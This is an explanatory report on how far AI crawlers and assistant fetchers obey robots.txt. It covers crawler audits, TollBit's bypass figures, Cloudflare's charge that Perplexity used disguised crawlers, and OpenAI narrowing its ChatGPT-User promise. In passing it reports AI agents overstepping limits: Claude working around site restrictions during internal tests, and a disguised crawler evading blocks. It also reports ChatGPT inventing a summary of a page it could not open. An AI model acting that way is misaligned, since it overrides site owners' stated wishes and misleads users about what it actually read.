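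OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, obeyed robots.txt on the test sites through March 2025. That same month, its assistant's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, fetched a page it had just been told not to fetch. The comparison is imperfect because the websites were different, but whether a company obeys seems to depend partly on the product, so a good record for its training crawler should not be taken as evidence that its assistant obeys.

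Third-party apps built on ChatGPT had the worst record of obeying robots.txt. Many of them retrieve web pages through servers that OpenAI does not run. *Somesite* tested the 5,000 most popular apps in a public directory by telling each one to fetch a page from a site the researchers controlled, and traced the requests to 23 crawlers.

| What the 23 third-party crawlers did | Number |
| --- | --- |
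| Read robots.txt and obeyed | 1 |
| Tried to read it but had a bug | 1 |
| Usually did not read it | 1 |
| Never read it | 20 |

OpenAI's policy on robots.txt covered only its own servers, though someone using ChatGPT at the time might reasonably have thought it covered everything the assistant did. Many of the outside developers may never have heard of the protocol, since a program that downloads one page takes a few lines of code and works without checking robots.txt.

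Cui and colleagues also looked for violations by questioning AI assistants. They picked five websites that closed their pages to ChatGPT-User, including Amazon, Billboard and Rotten Tomatoes, and wrote 20 questions for each about current prices or rankings. ChatGPT's average accuracy ranged from 36% to 60% across the sites. The researchers take this as proof that it was reading the closed pages. The results suggest that it was, but other websites repeat film scores and chart positions, and a search index may hold a recent copy of a price. On questions about a site that sells security cameras, ChatGPT was right 60% of the time and Perplexity 56%, while assistants from Cohere and You.com got nothing right. Those two may have been obeying robots.txt, or they may just have been worse at finding information.

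Some visitors use names that site owners could not have known to block. When the researchers used the Deep Research feature in Google's Gemini, their server recorded a visitor called "Google", which matched none of the crawler names in Google's documentation.

### Closed pages inside the models

A server log can show that a crawler took a page, but not whether the page ended up in a model. Cui and colleagues tried to find out by checking whether models could reproduce text from sites that disallow AI crawlers. They started with 582,281 robots.txt files, collected in April 2024 from the million most popular domains, and found 42,930 that mention at least one of 18 crawlers connected with AI models. They took 2,622 sentences from English-language sites that disallowed all the crawlers they wanted to study, keeping only sentences that Google could not find elsewhere on the web.

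They then gave a model one sentence from an article and asked it for the next. They scored the answer with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two sentences share in the same order. The threshold for counting a sentence as memorised was 0.83, which is the score when two 12-word sentences share ten words in the same order (10 ÷ 12).

| Model | Sentences at or above 0.83, out of 1,796 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
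| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 112 | 6.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95 | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65 | 3.6% |
| Command-R (Cohere) | 33 | 1.8% |

These add up to 305 matches in 7,184 attempts, or about 4%. The paper's text gives 382 matches, and 107 above a stricter threshold of 0.9, where the table has 83 for these four models. The table's totals for all seven models in the study, including three with public weights, are 388 and 107, so the text may be giving the totals for all seven, with a small error in the first.

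The prompt is a bigger problem. The researchers could not directly control the vocabulary of the four commercial models, so they gave each model words from the real next sentence and told it to include them in its answer. A capable model can often put a dozen given words into a sensible order without having seen the sentence before. The researchers tested their method on OPT, an older Meta model whose training text is known, and it produced no false matches. But they describe that test for the version used on models with public weights, which did not rely on such a prompt.

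Even if every match is genuine, it wouldn't show that a crawler had disobeyed, because a company could have collected the articles before any of these rules existed. All the sentences tested on these four models date from before 10 May 2023. The first recorded sighting of Anthropic's earlier crawler name, anthropic-ai, was on 18 May. OpenAI announced GPTBot on 7 August, and Google announced Google-Extended on 28 September. Among the popular sites that the researchers followed through archived files, the median one that added a rule for GPTBot took 27 days to do so.

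The text may also have come from a third party. Cui and colleagues found 1,583 domains, including the academic publisher Elsevier's, that disallowed GPTBot entirely but gave full access to Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Text from these domains could still reach AI developers through Common Crawl. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that licensing deals and companies that resell web data could also explain some matches.

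Many website owners never properly blocked crawlers from their pages. Of 98 websites whose terms explicitly forbid AI training, only 43 blocked GPTBot from the whole site, and 18 placed no restrictions on any of the 13 crawlers that the researchers checked. In another 74 robots.txt files, owners tried to block crawlers from a site with an asterisk where the protocol requires a slash. Weather.com's file was among them, and a widely used robots.txt parser interpreted its rule as permission to fetch the page. FineWeb, a large public training collection built from Common Crawl's pages, contains 197,151 pages from websites whose terms forbid AI training. A crawler can therefore obey robots.txt and still take a lot of text that the owners did not want it to have.

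### TollBit's rising count

The longest data series on robots.txt violations comes from TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and titled its report on the first half of 2026 "The Bad Bots". TollBit also sells a paywall for bots and licensed access to publishers' pages, so it benefits when publishers believe robots.txt does not work.

| Period | TollBit's figure | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
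| Q4 2024 | 3.3% | Requests by all AI bots that bypassed robots.txt |
| March 2025 | More than 26 million | Scrapes that bypassed robots.txt |
| Q2 2025 | 13.26% | Requests by all AI bots that bypassed robots.txt |
| Q4 2025 | 30% | Scrapes by all AI bots that bypassed robots.txt |
| First half of 2026 | About 15% | Identified page fetchers that reached closed pages on European sites |

TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) gives the count for March 2025, and its report on the following quarter (TollBit, 2025) gives the 3.3% and 13.26% figures. The trade publication Digiday reported the 30%. The latest figure comes from PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). It covers only AI page fetchers in Europe, so the apparent drop from 30% to 15% does not mean that compliance improved.

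AI bots made one visit for every 200 human visits at the start of 2025 and one for every 31 at the end, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. Multiplying these ratios by TollBit's bypass rates of 3.3% and 30% suggests that publishers went from roughly one bypass for every 6,000 human visits to one for every 100. The calculation is rough because the set of websites that TollBit monitors kept changing.

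The increase does not mean that crawlers became sixty times less obedient, because the bypass share also depends on how many pages are closed. TollBit divides the requests that reached closed pages by all requests, including requests for open pages. If a crawler never reads robots.txt and 20% of the pages it wants are closed, its bypass share is 20%. If site owners close another 10% of those pages, its share rises to 30% even though the crawler behaves as before.

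The mix of bots also changed. TechRadar reports that training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while fetches to answer users' questions rose by about 33%. Suppose training crawlers made 60% of requests and bypassed robots.txt in 5% of them, while fetchers made the other 40% and bypassed it in 40% of theirs. The overall share of requests bypassing robots.txt would be 19%. The changes TechRadar describes would raise it to about 23%, even if every bot behaved as before. TollBit's share more than doubled over the same period, so with numbers like these the change in mix would explain only a small part of the rise. New disallow rules or worse behaviour could each explain more, but the published totals don't separate the two.

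ChatGPT-User had the worst figure at the end of 2025, when 42% of its scrapes were of sites that had explicitly blocked it. A program that ignored robots.txt completely would get the same result if 42% of the pages its users asked about were on sites that blocked it, so it doesn't follow that ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt the other 58% of the time.

In the 2026 report, ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and You.com's Youbot each reached closed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. This figure is more informative because it leaves out sites with no rule to break. It may still understate how often ChatGPT-User ignores the file, because the crawler has no occasion to ignore it on sites that no user asks about.

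A low count of violations can be just as misleading. PPC Land points out that a bot nobody has named in robots.txt cannot break a rule against it. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America, so it has fewer rules to break in Europe. Some apparent violations may be delays, since OpenAI says its search systems can take about 24 hours to adjust to a new robots.txt file.

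In a comparison of 3,906 publishers, TollBit found that bots ignored robots.txt files more often on European sites than on North American ones, even though European sites name the newer fetchers less often, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. More rules can't easily explain that difference, and nobody seems to know the reason for it.

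Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* disagrees, maintaining that the vast majority of AI companies' training crawlers obey robots.txt. It accuses companies that sell bot blocking of "selective framing." Known Agents offers a service that keeps robots.txt files up to date, so it has an interest in people believing that the files work. But both companies may be right, because Known Agents' claim is about training crawlers, while TollBit's worst offender is a user-triggered fetcher. The academic tests found roughly the same divide in compliance between the two types of bot.

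### One crawler, several scores

ScalePost, which helps publishers license their content to AI companies, has published data showing that 0.15% of AI bots' requests were for robots.txt. This figure doesn't measure how often bots obey the file, because a crawler doesn't need to reread it before every page. If a crawler reads robots.txt once and then fetches 666 pages that the file allows, it has obeyed every rule, and about 0.15% of its requests were for robots.txt.

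ScalePost and Kim and colleagues in effect measure the same thing, the share of a crawler's requests that go to robots.txt. A low share means that the crawler is breaking the rules if everything else on the site is closed to crawlers, but not if the site is open.

A hypothetical crawler shows how much measures of compliance can differ. It is set to collect 1,000 pages, 50 from each of 20 websites. Twelve of the sites are open to crawlers and eight are completely closed. The crawler reads robots.txt once on every site. It then takes all 600 open pages, no pages from six of the closed sites, and all 50 pages from each of the other two. That makes 720 requests: 20 for robots.txt, 600 for open pages and 100 for closed ones.

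| What one counts | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed pages that the crawler left alone | 300 ÷ 400 | 75% |
| Requests that reached closed pages, as TollBit counts them | 100 ÷ 720 | 13.9% |
| Requests for robots.txt, as ScalePost counts them | 20 ÷ 720 | 2.8% |
| Requests for robots.txt on one closed site, as in the Duke study | 1 ÷ 1 or 1 ÷ 51 | 1.00 or 0.02 |
| Whether it obeyed on one test site, as in *Somesite* | | Yes on six sites, no on two |

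Most people who ask how often a crawler obeys robots.txt want the 75%, the share of closed pages that it decided not to fetch. No website can calculate this figure, because a server log records only the requests a crawler makes, not the 300 closed pages it decided to skip. The company that runs the crawler could keep a record of those pages, but it has the most to lose by publishing a bad one.

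## How companies get pages that robots.txt closes to them

By 2026, most of the recorded visits to closed pages had broken no promise. Some companies had never agreed to follow robots.txt, others had decided that it didn't cover certain visits, and some text came from third parties that had crawled it themselves. But there is also evidence of broken promises. The most important case is OpenAI, which seems to have broken its promise about ChatGPT-User for some time before withdrawing it.

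### A crawler whose owner promised nothing

ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, ignored robots.txt on the San Diego and Chicago test site. This went against the custom of most large operators but apparently broke no promise, since the researchers had found none from ByteDance to obey the file.

The Internet Archive announced and explained its departure from robots.txt, but outsiders have to infer ByteDance's position from server logs. ByteDance's crawler does at least identify itself as Bytespider, so a site owner who sees that name in the logs can block it at the server.

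A voluntary rule does not bind a company that hasn't agreed to it. ByteDance, which develops large AI models, is not among the sixteen companies that signed the safety commitments at Seoul.

### Perplexity and the disguised visitor

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of fetching closed pages under a false identity. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity could still access their content after they had closed their sites to it in robots.txt and set their firewalls to block both of its declared programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

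In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe how Cloudflare tested the complaint. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to bar all crawlers from them, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers at the firewall. When Cloudflare's staff then asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity gave detailed answers about their content.

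According to Cloudflare, when the firewall blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests came instead from a crawler disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, using internet addresses outside the range that Perplexity publishes. Cloudflare estimated that the disguised crawler made 3–6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20–25 million from the declared one. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised crawler too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer, which suggests that this crawler had been supplying the details.

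Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare then removed the ban from robots.txt but showed ChatGPT-User a block page, and it stopped again. No other visitor came in its place. Cloudflare had closed the entire site, so this result doesn't contradict the March 2025 log, in which ChatGPT-User ignored a ban on a single directory.

Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that Cloudflare had mistaken BrowserBase's 3–6 million requests for Perplexity's. BrowserBase runs browsers in the cloud for its customers, and Perplexity said it used the service for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also complained that Cloudflare had obscured its method and would not answer questions about it.

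The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 67 (3,000,000 ÷ 45,000). Outsiders can't tell which is closer, because Cloudflare described only in general terms the machine learning and network signals it used to identify the traffic. But even 45,000 requests a day would be plenty to answer the experiment's few test questions, and Perplexity didn't say in its reply how it had learned the contents of pages from which Cloudflare had blocked both of its declared programs. If BrowserBase fetched those pages for Perplexity, the owner had still turned Perplexity away and then received a visitor it could not recognise.

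Cloudflare stood to gain from the accusation because it had announced new tools for blocking bots a month earlier. But the blogger Robb Knight had already made the same accusation in June 2024. *Perplexity AI Is Lying about Their User Agent* (Werdmuller, 2024) recounts his report that Perplexity was loading pages without its advertised name and from IP addresses outside its advertised range.

Perplexity holds that robots.txt does not bind the program that fetches pages for its users, so those fetches were consistent with its position. But it had also told website owners which names and addresses its programs use, and owners relied on that information to block them. If Cloudflare and Knight are right, that information was misleading, and in that respect Perplexity broke a promise.

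### How OpenAI withdrew a promise

OpenAI launched web browsing in ChatGPT in May 2023 and switched it off on 3 July because it could show people paywalled articles. It brought browsing back on 27 September (Search Engine Land, *ChatGPT Browse with Bing returns after being disabled 3 months ago*). OpenAI said that ChatGPT now followed robots.txt and identified itself "so sites can control how ChatGPT interacts with them", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Relaunches Browse With Bing Respecting Robots.txt Protocols* (2023). This was clearly a promise to follow robots.txt when fetching pages for users.

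Obeying robots.txt made ChatGPT less useful. In May 2024 Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, gave ChatGPT the address of one of his own articles and asked for a summary. As the programmer Willison (2024) noted, The Verge's robots.txt disallowed ChatGPT-User, so ChatGPT couldn't open the page and made up a summary. ChatGPT could have obeyed the file and told Patel that it couldn't open the page, but he still wouldn't have had a summary, and a rival that ignored robots.txt could have supplied one.

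OpenAI withdrew the promise on 9 December 2025, a little over 26 months after making it, when it edited its crawler documentation. Pieter Serraris, a digital marketing consultant, noticed the edit and posted about it on LinkedIn, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* (2025).

The same edit expanded ChatGPT-User's role to include fetching pages for custom versions of ChatGPT and for their connections to outside applications, so the exemption now covers more kinds of visits than the original browsing feature made.

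OpenAI still tells advertisers that its crawlers respect robots.txt and that crawling ["will stop immediately"](S25) if the file closes a page. It can say this without contradicting itself because it doesn't count ChatGPT-User as an automatic crawler. A site owner who reads only the advice to advertisers could easily conclude, wrongly, that robots.txt also stops ChatGPT-User.

### What the other companies claim

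| Company | Earlier position or record | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Promised to follow robots.txt when browsing (September 2023) | Rules "may not apply" |
| Google | User-triggered fetchers generally ignore the rules (May 2024) | The same, and the category now includes AI agents |
| Meta | May bypass the rules when a user initiates a fetch (December 2024) | May bypass them, with a wider list of purposes |
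| Perplexity | Argued that user-driven fetches are not crawling (August 2025) | Generally ignores the rules |
| Anthropic | Claude-User appeared to obey (May 2025) | Honours the rules |

Of these five companies, only OpenAI is known to have promised that its assistant would follow robots.txt and then withdrawn the promise. Google already had its exemption in May 2024, when the examples it gave were a tool that verifies who owns a site and a feature that retrieves news feeds. Google later added Google-Agent, a much more capable program that browses websites and carries out tasks on them, to the same category, so it didn't have to change its rule to exempt the program.

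In December 2024 Meta described Meta-ExternalFetcher as a program that fetched individual links at a user's request, and said that it might bypass robots.txt for that reason. By 2026 Meta had added that the program supports "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities". Meta still says that users request the fetches, so the addition may only mean that Meta learns from visits users have asked for. But improving an AI agent also benefits Meta, and the new wording makes it hard to tell whether a fetch is only for the user.

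A company that reserves the right to ignore robots.txt may still obey it. Meta's assistant obeyed a ban in the November 2024 test, weeks before the December copy of the policy in which Meta reserves that right.

Anthropic lets owners close their sites to Claude-User and says that its bots will not try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Willison (2025) observed informally that Claude-User appeared to obey robots.txt. Anthropic's policy page covers three bots and refers readers elsewhere for Claude-Agent, the name for browsers that Anthropic hosts and Claude operates. The commitment about the three bots therefore doesn't automatically extend to Claude-Agent.

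AI agents also make such promises harder to keep. An engineer can program a simple fetcher to check robots.txt before every visit, but an agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and may choose one its developer has ruled out. In *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Southern (2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic disclosed this in October 2026 and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

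Some agents have no user-agent name that site owners can list in robots.txt. Muse, Meta's personal agent, had none, so Amazon relied on its conditions of use to keep it out, according to Manic (2026) in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

### Is an assistant a browser?

The best argument for the exemption is that the assistant acts as the user's browser, which is how Search Engine Journal explains Google's position on Google-Agent. An assistant that opens one page for one person also puts about as much load on the server as that person would.

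Google's category also includes Read Aloud, which fetches a page and speaks it when a user asks. It would be odd if a publisher's ban on robots could stop someone from listening to an article that anyone may read. Perplexity argues the point more broadly, saying it uses pages immediately to answer the user's question, without storing them or training on them. It warns of a "two-tiered internet" in which infrastructure companies decide which tools people can read with.

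This argument is good when the user has chosen the page, as when Google's NotebookLM fetches addresses that its users supply as sources. In Perplexity's own example, though, someone asks for the latest reviews of a new restaurant, and Perplexity finds relevant websites, reads them and writes a summary. The user never named a website and may not care which ones Perplexity reads, so Perplexity is acting more like a search engine that crawls on demand than like a browser.

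An assistant may also tell a user what a page contains without sending the owner a visitor. Perplexity says it doesn't train on the text, but the owner can lose the reader whether or not it does.

When a rule names ChatGPT-User, the owner's meaning is also hard to dispute, because OpenAI uses that name only for fetching pages for ChatGPT's users. A company can reasonably doubt that a general ban on robots written in 2005 was meant for AI assistants, since the owner was not thinking of them. But when OpenAI ignores a rule that names ChatGPT-User, it is overruling the owner, even if its reasons are good.

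An assistant can also work without the exemption. When Perplexity claimed that Cloudflare misunderstood AI assistants, Daring Fireball (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT had passed the same test. OpenAI moved towards Perplexity's position four months later, so ChatGPT is no longer much of an example, but it had shown that a popular assistant could respect robots.txt. Anthropic says that Claude-User still does.

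The exemption is therefore reasonable when the user has picked the page, and less so as the program makes more of the choices. None of the four companies that claim the exemption makes this distinction. It also matters a great deal whether the program identifies itself, because an owner who can't rely on robots.txt can still set the server to refuse a fetcher by name, as Fox (2026) recommends in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*. The owner keeps that remedy against a company that claims the exemption openly, but loses it when the visitor is disguised.

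### Copies from somebody else

A company can keep its own crawler off a site and still get the text from someone else who has crawled it. Common Crawl is the best-known supplier. PPC Land reports that Common Crawl provides training data to major AI companies, including OpenAI, and that its crawler, CCBot, has overtaken GPTBot as the most widely blocked among the thousand most popular websites. Publishers have also objected to Common Crawl supplying paywalled articles to AI companies.

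In Common Crawl's defence, CCBot obeyed robots.txt when researchers tested it, and owners can block it by name. The owners of the 1,583 domains that blocked GPTBot but left CCBot full access could have blocked both. Some may have wanted to stay in a public archive with uses besides AI training, and others probably didn't know where AI companies get their text.

It is hard to say whether an AI company breaks a promise by using these copies. OpenAI writes that disallowing GPTBot "indicates a site's content should not be used in training" its models. This most naturally covers the site's content wherever OpenAI gets it, but the sentence only describes what the owner is signalling. OpenAI's crawler documentation does not say that the company removes such sites from data that others supply, and Anthropic's wording about ClaudeBot leaves the same gap. An owner can see in a server log whether GPTBot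 visited, but has no comparable way to check whether a training collection includes the site.

Claude searches the web through the search engine Brave, according to Fox, who adds that blocking Googlebot also blocks Brave. A site that blocks all three of Anthropic's bots but allows Googlebot may therefore still appear in Claude's search results. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's policy, which states only that blocking Claude-SearchBot "may reduce" a site's visibility.

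Companies that resell web data add a step between the site owner and the AI developer, so the developer's name may never appear in the owner's logs. Sometimes a developer doesn't need to copy the closed page. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's disguised crawler, Perplexity put together an answer from other sources, including other websites. A newspaper's restrictions on its own pages don't apply to open websites that retell its stories.

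### The tool that was due by 2025

In May 2024 OpenAI acknowledged that existing controls were "incomplete solutions", because many creators don't control the websites where their work appears, and other people quote, repost and remix it. An illustrator who posts pictures on DeviantArt, for instance, can't edit the site's robots.txt.

OpenAI planned a tool called Media Manager that would let creators say what they owned and whether OpenAI could train on it. The tool would recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources, so a creator's choice would apply to the work wherever it appeared. OpenAI said it aimed to have the tool in place by 2025 and hoped to set a standard for the industry, according to VentureBeat (2024).

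By the start of 2025, OpenAI had not delivered Media Manager, its opt-out tool. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* quotes a TechCrunch report in which people familiar with the matter said the company had rarely treated the tool as an important launch. One former employee did not remember anyone working on it, though that person may not have known about every project. OpenAI had warned that the tool would need cutting-edge research, but the difficulty of that research doesn't explain the delay if hardly anyone was working on it.

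OpenAI's crawler documentation in 2026 still offers site owners robots.txt rules and does not mention Media Manager. In October 2026 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic backed a common training opt-out, but it is also a line in robots.txt, according to Fox. It won't help the illustrator, who still needs DeviantArt to add the line to its robots.txt file.

OpenAI had called the date a goal, so it missed a target but did not strictly break a commitment. The difference matters little to creators, because a model keeps what it has learned from a picture, and a later start means that more work can't be withdrawn. OpenAI could also use the announcement to answer its critics straight away, while most of the cost of building and honouring the tool would have come later.

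### Broken promises and narrow ones

Estimates of Perplexity's declared and disguised requests give a rough idea of the proportions. On Cloudflare's figures, between 11% (3 ÷ 28) and 23% (6 ÷ 26) of the total were disguised. On Perplexity's own figure for BrowserBase, the share was at most about 0.2%. Either way, more than three quarters of the requests came from a program that gave its real name and that Perplexity did not consider bound by robots.txt. These totals include visits to open pages, so they don't show how many closed pages Perplexity got by each method.

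In TollBit's data for the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on more European sites than any other AI fetcher, Search Engine Journal reports. By then OpenAI no longer promised that ChatGPT-User would obey robots.txt. Bytespider was also among the worst offenders, and its owner, ByteDance, is not known to have made any such promise.

TollBit found that 42% of ChatGPT-User's scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 were of sites that had explicitly blocked it. On 9 December, with 23 of the quarter's 92 days (25%) left, OpenAI dropped its promise to follow robots.txt. If traffic was spread evenly over the quarter, only 25% of the scrapes came after that change. Even if all of those were of blocked sites, scrapes of blocked sites equal to at least 17% of the quarter's total must have happened while the promise was still in place.

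That calculation assumes that TollBit's figure is right and that few of the visitors were impostors using ChatGPT-User's name. Cloudflare had seen the program obey robots.txt in August, so its behaviour may have changed during the autumn or varied from site to site. Still, going by these numbers, OpenAI seems to have been breaking its promise on a large scale before it changed the promise to fit what it was doing.

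Server logs probably understate the number of broken promises, because they can't identify crawlers that disguise themselves successfully. They also miss all the text that developers get through third parties, most of which no promise clearly covers. The best-known training crawlers mostly obeyed the rules that their owners had publicly accepted. AI companies probably obtained more closed pages because their promises were narrow than because they broke them, though nobody has measured this directly. But OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT-User was originally broader. OpenAI narrowed it in its documentation in December 2025, so a count of broken promises would have shown its record improving then, even though the documentation was the only thing known for certain to have changed.

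## What blocking, payment, courts and regulators added

Regulation has changed a large company's behavior more clearly than anything else added to robots.txt. Google ran AI summaries in its search results for just over two years without giving websites a separate way to opt out of them. On the day Britain's competition regulator proposed requiring an opt-out, Google said it was exploring one, and it began testing one about four months later. Technical blocks mostly stop crawlers that identify themselves, and the largest known payments have gone to large publishers and platforms. An American judge has ruled that ignoring robots.txt does not break the law against bypassing digital locks, while European copyright law gives a machine-readable opt-out some legal force.

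### Refusing the request

Several publishers have told Digiday that robots.txt is "unfit for purpose", because nothing happens to a company that ignores it. Cloudflare can block crawlers outright, because requests to its customers' websites pass through its network first. On 1 July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, who could still choose to let them in.

*Cloudflare: 416 billion AI bot requests blocked since July* (2025) reports a statement by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, that the company had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots between July and early December. That is about 2.7 billion a day, but it doesn't show whether any company changed its behaviour. A crawler that obeys a disallow rule makes no request for Cloudflare to block, so it doesn't affect the total. If another ignores the rule and tries a thousand pages, it adds a thousand,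 so the total would rise if crawlers became more persistent.

In Cloudflare's August 2025 test, a block page stopped ChatGPT-User, but Cloudflare says Perplexity got around one with a disguised crawler. If so, the block changed how Perplexity got the pages but didn't stop it from getting them.

Cloudflare's blocking depends heavily on operators being honest. Cloudflare's *Block AI bots* explains that each setting blocks verified bots by their classified purpose, along with some unverified bots that seem to have the same purpose. To get a bot verified, its operator must identify itself honestly and not abuse the access it gets. Lee and Becker write in *Your site, your rules* that a bot caught abusing site owners' stated preferences will lose its verified status. Cloudflare serves more than 20% of web domains and blocks unverified bots by default, so losing that status would seriously hurt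 a company that crawls under its own name.

But Cloudflare first has to catch the bot. It can see a request, but not what the operator later does with the text. A crawler that collected pages for search would look normal even if its operator then quietly passed them to a training team. AI agents are also difficult to identify, because Claude or Gemini can operate an ordinary Chrome browser. Lee and Becker concede that their proposed way of passing on an operator's identity may work only for "users who can afford to be identifiable."

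Cloudflare has a lot to gain when websites block crawlers or charge for access. It sells bot management to large customers and runs a marketplace where crawler operators can pay for pages. It also lobbied the British regulator to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, and set out that position in *Google's AI advantage*.

### The threat to block Googlebot

A site owner can block GPTBot and stay in Google's search results. Googlebot is harder to block because Google uses the pages it collects for both search and AI. Mixed-purpose crawlers account for 36.6% of the crawling in a Cloudflare chart reproduced in *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*.

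In July 2026 Cloudflare announced rules that it hoped would encourage companies to use separate crawlers for these purposes, as Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* reports. Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September, any site that blocked training would also block crawlers that combined training with search, including Googlebot, Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot. On new domains, Cloudflare would by default block training crawlers and AI agents from pages with advertisements. *Cloudflare's AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that existing customers on the free plan would also move to the new defaults unless they opted out.

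The plan was weak because it would have hurt Cloudflare's own customers first. A shop that blocked Googlebot could disappear from Google's results, while Google would hardly notice the loss of one shop. Google would have noticed if a fifth of the web had blocked it together, but each site owner could avoid the damage by opting out and leaving the blocking to others. In August, Montti (2026), in *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites*, passed on a claim that this kind of blocking was already keeping Google from indexing sites. The evidence was anecdotal, but such a rumour would give most owners a reason to opt out.

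Cloudflare softened the plan before the deadline. Lee, in *Say it once*, describes a new setting that writes a no-training rule into the site's robots.txt and still admits a mixed-purpose crawler if its operator meets four conditions:

- It obeys the no-training rule.
- It lets owners opt out of AI summaries.
- It shows owners which of their pages were available for training, and gives them data on how search used their content.
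- It can show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's ordinary search results.

When a site owner disallows training, Cloudflare still blocks mixed-purpose crawlers that fail these conditions. It also dropped default blocks for new sites that don't rely on advertising.

On 15 September, Cloudflare announced an "Accountable" designation and a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft in *Have it both ways* (2026). Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs, while Bing's support for opting out through robots.txt was still pending.

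For the largest search companies, Cloudflare replaced a planned block with a line in robots.txt. The line is easier to enforce than it was in 1994, because a company that breaks its word could lose access to Cloudflare's customers. But it is unclear how much Google gave up, since it had offered a training opt-out since 2023 and by September was already under a British order to provide an opt-out from AI summaries and give publishers more data. Cloudflare may have had more influence on the change at Bing, though Microsoft could have planned it anyway.

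### Charging for pages

Blocking also lets site owners charge crawlers for access. Under Pay Per Crawl, which Cloudflare launched with its 2025 defaults, a crawler that requests a priced page receives an error code meaning "payment required" and the price. It can then repeat the request and agree to pay. Cloudflare bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site.

Lee and Becker mention the marketplace in their anniversary post but don't give its revenue or the number of paying crawlers. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent each, the 2.7 billion requests that Cloudflare blocked each day would bring in $2.7 million a day, or nearly $1 billion a year. Actual income would be far lower, because an operator that had to pay for every request would make fewer of them and could do without many of the pages or get the same facts elsewhere.

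Charging by the crawl also works badly for AI search, since an assistant can fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers. By 2026 Cloudflare was more worried about AI search than about training. Conroy writes that the threat had moved from "a handful of training crawlers you can block" to the rebuilding of search around AI. Cloudflare therefore planned to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). It also announced a tool for charging chosen visitors, human or automated, but at first opened only a waiting list.

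In September 2025, a group of publishers and web companies launched Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which lets site owners ask for money in a standard form. An owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of licence terms, which can include a fee for each crawl or for each time a model uses the work in an answer. Reddit, Yahoo and Ziff Davis were among the first supporters, but no large AI developer was. A crawler can ignore the terms as easily as a disallow rule unless somebody also blocks it. Fastly, a competitor of Cloudflare, agreed to turn away crawlers without a licence.

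The largest known payments come from private deals. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Cloudflare has counted more than 50 such agreements since 2023, very few compared with the number of websites that AI companies crawl.

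Blocking crawlers in robots.txt probably helped some publishers to bargain. But licensing deals can also cover archives, convenient data feeds and protection from lawsuits, and the reported totals don't separate the amounts paid for each. Paying for some pages also doesn't mean that a company follows robots.txt on others, since it may license text from publishers that could sue and still take text from sites that can't afford a lawyer.

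### Robots.txt in American courts

Ziff Davis owns more than 45 media brands, including CNET, IGN and Mashable, and puts few of its articles behind paywalls. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the company alleged that GPTBot had copied its articles despite instructions in robots.txt not to.

One of its claims relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure meets that definition if visitors normally need to apply some information, such as a password, or some process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work.

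A federal judge in New York dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, reasoned that robots.txt does not control access to a page, just as a "keep off the grass" sign does not control access to a lawn, because a crawler can fetch the page by simply disregarding the request. Stein also reasoned that even if robots.txt did control access, ignoring it would not be circumvention, which requires an action that disables the control, such as decrypting a file or hacking into a computer.

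Ziff Davis had cited a 2007 case in which another court treated robots.txt as an access control. In that case, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which at the time followed the file, had blocked users from seeing the archived pages. The file was a barrier only because the Archive had chosen to obey it.

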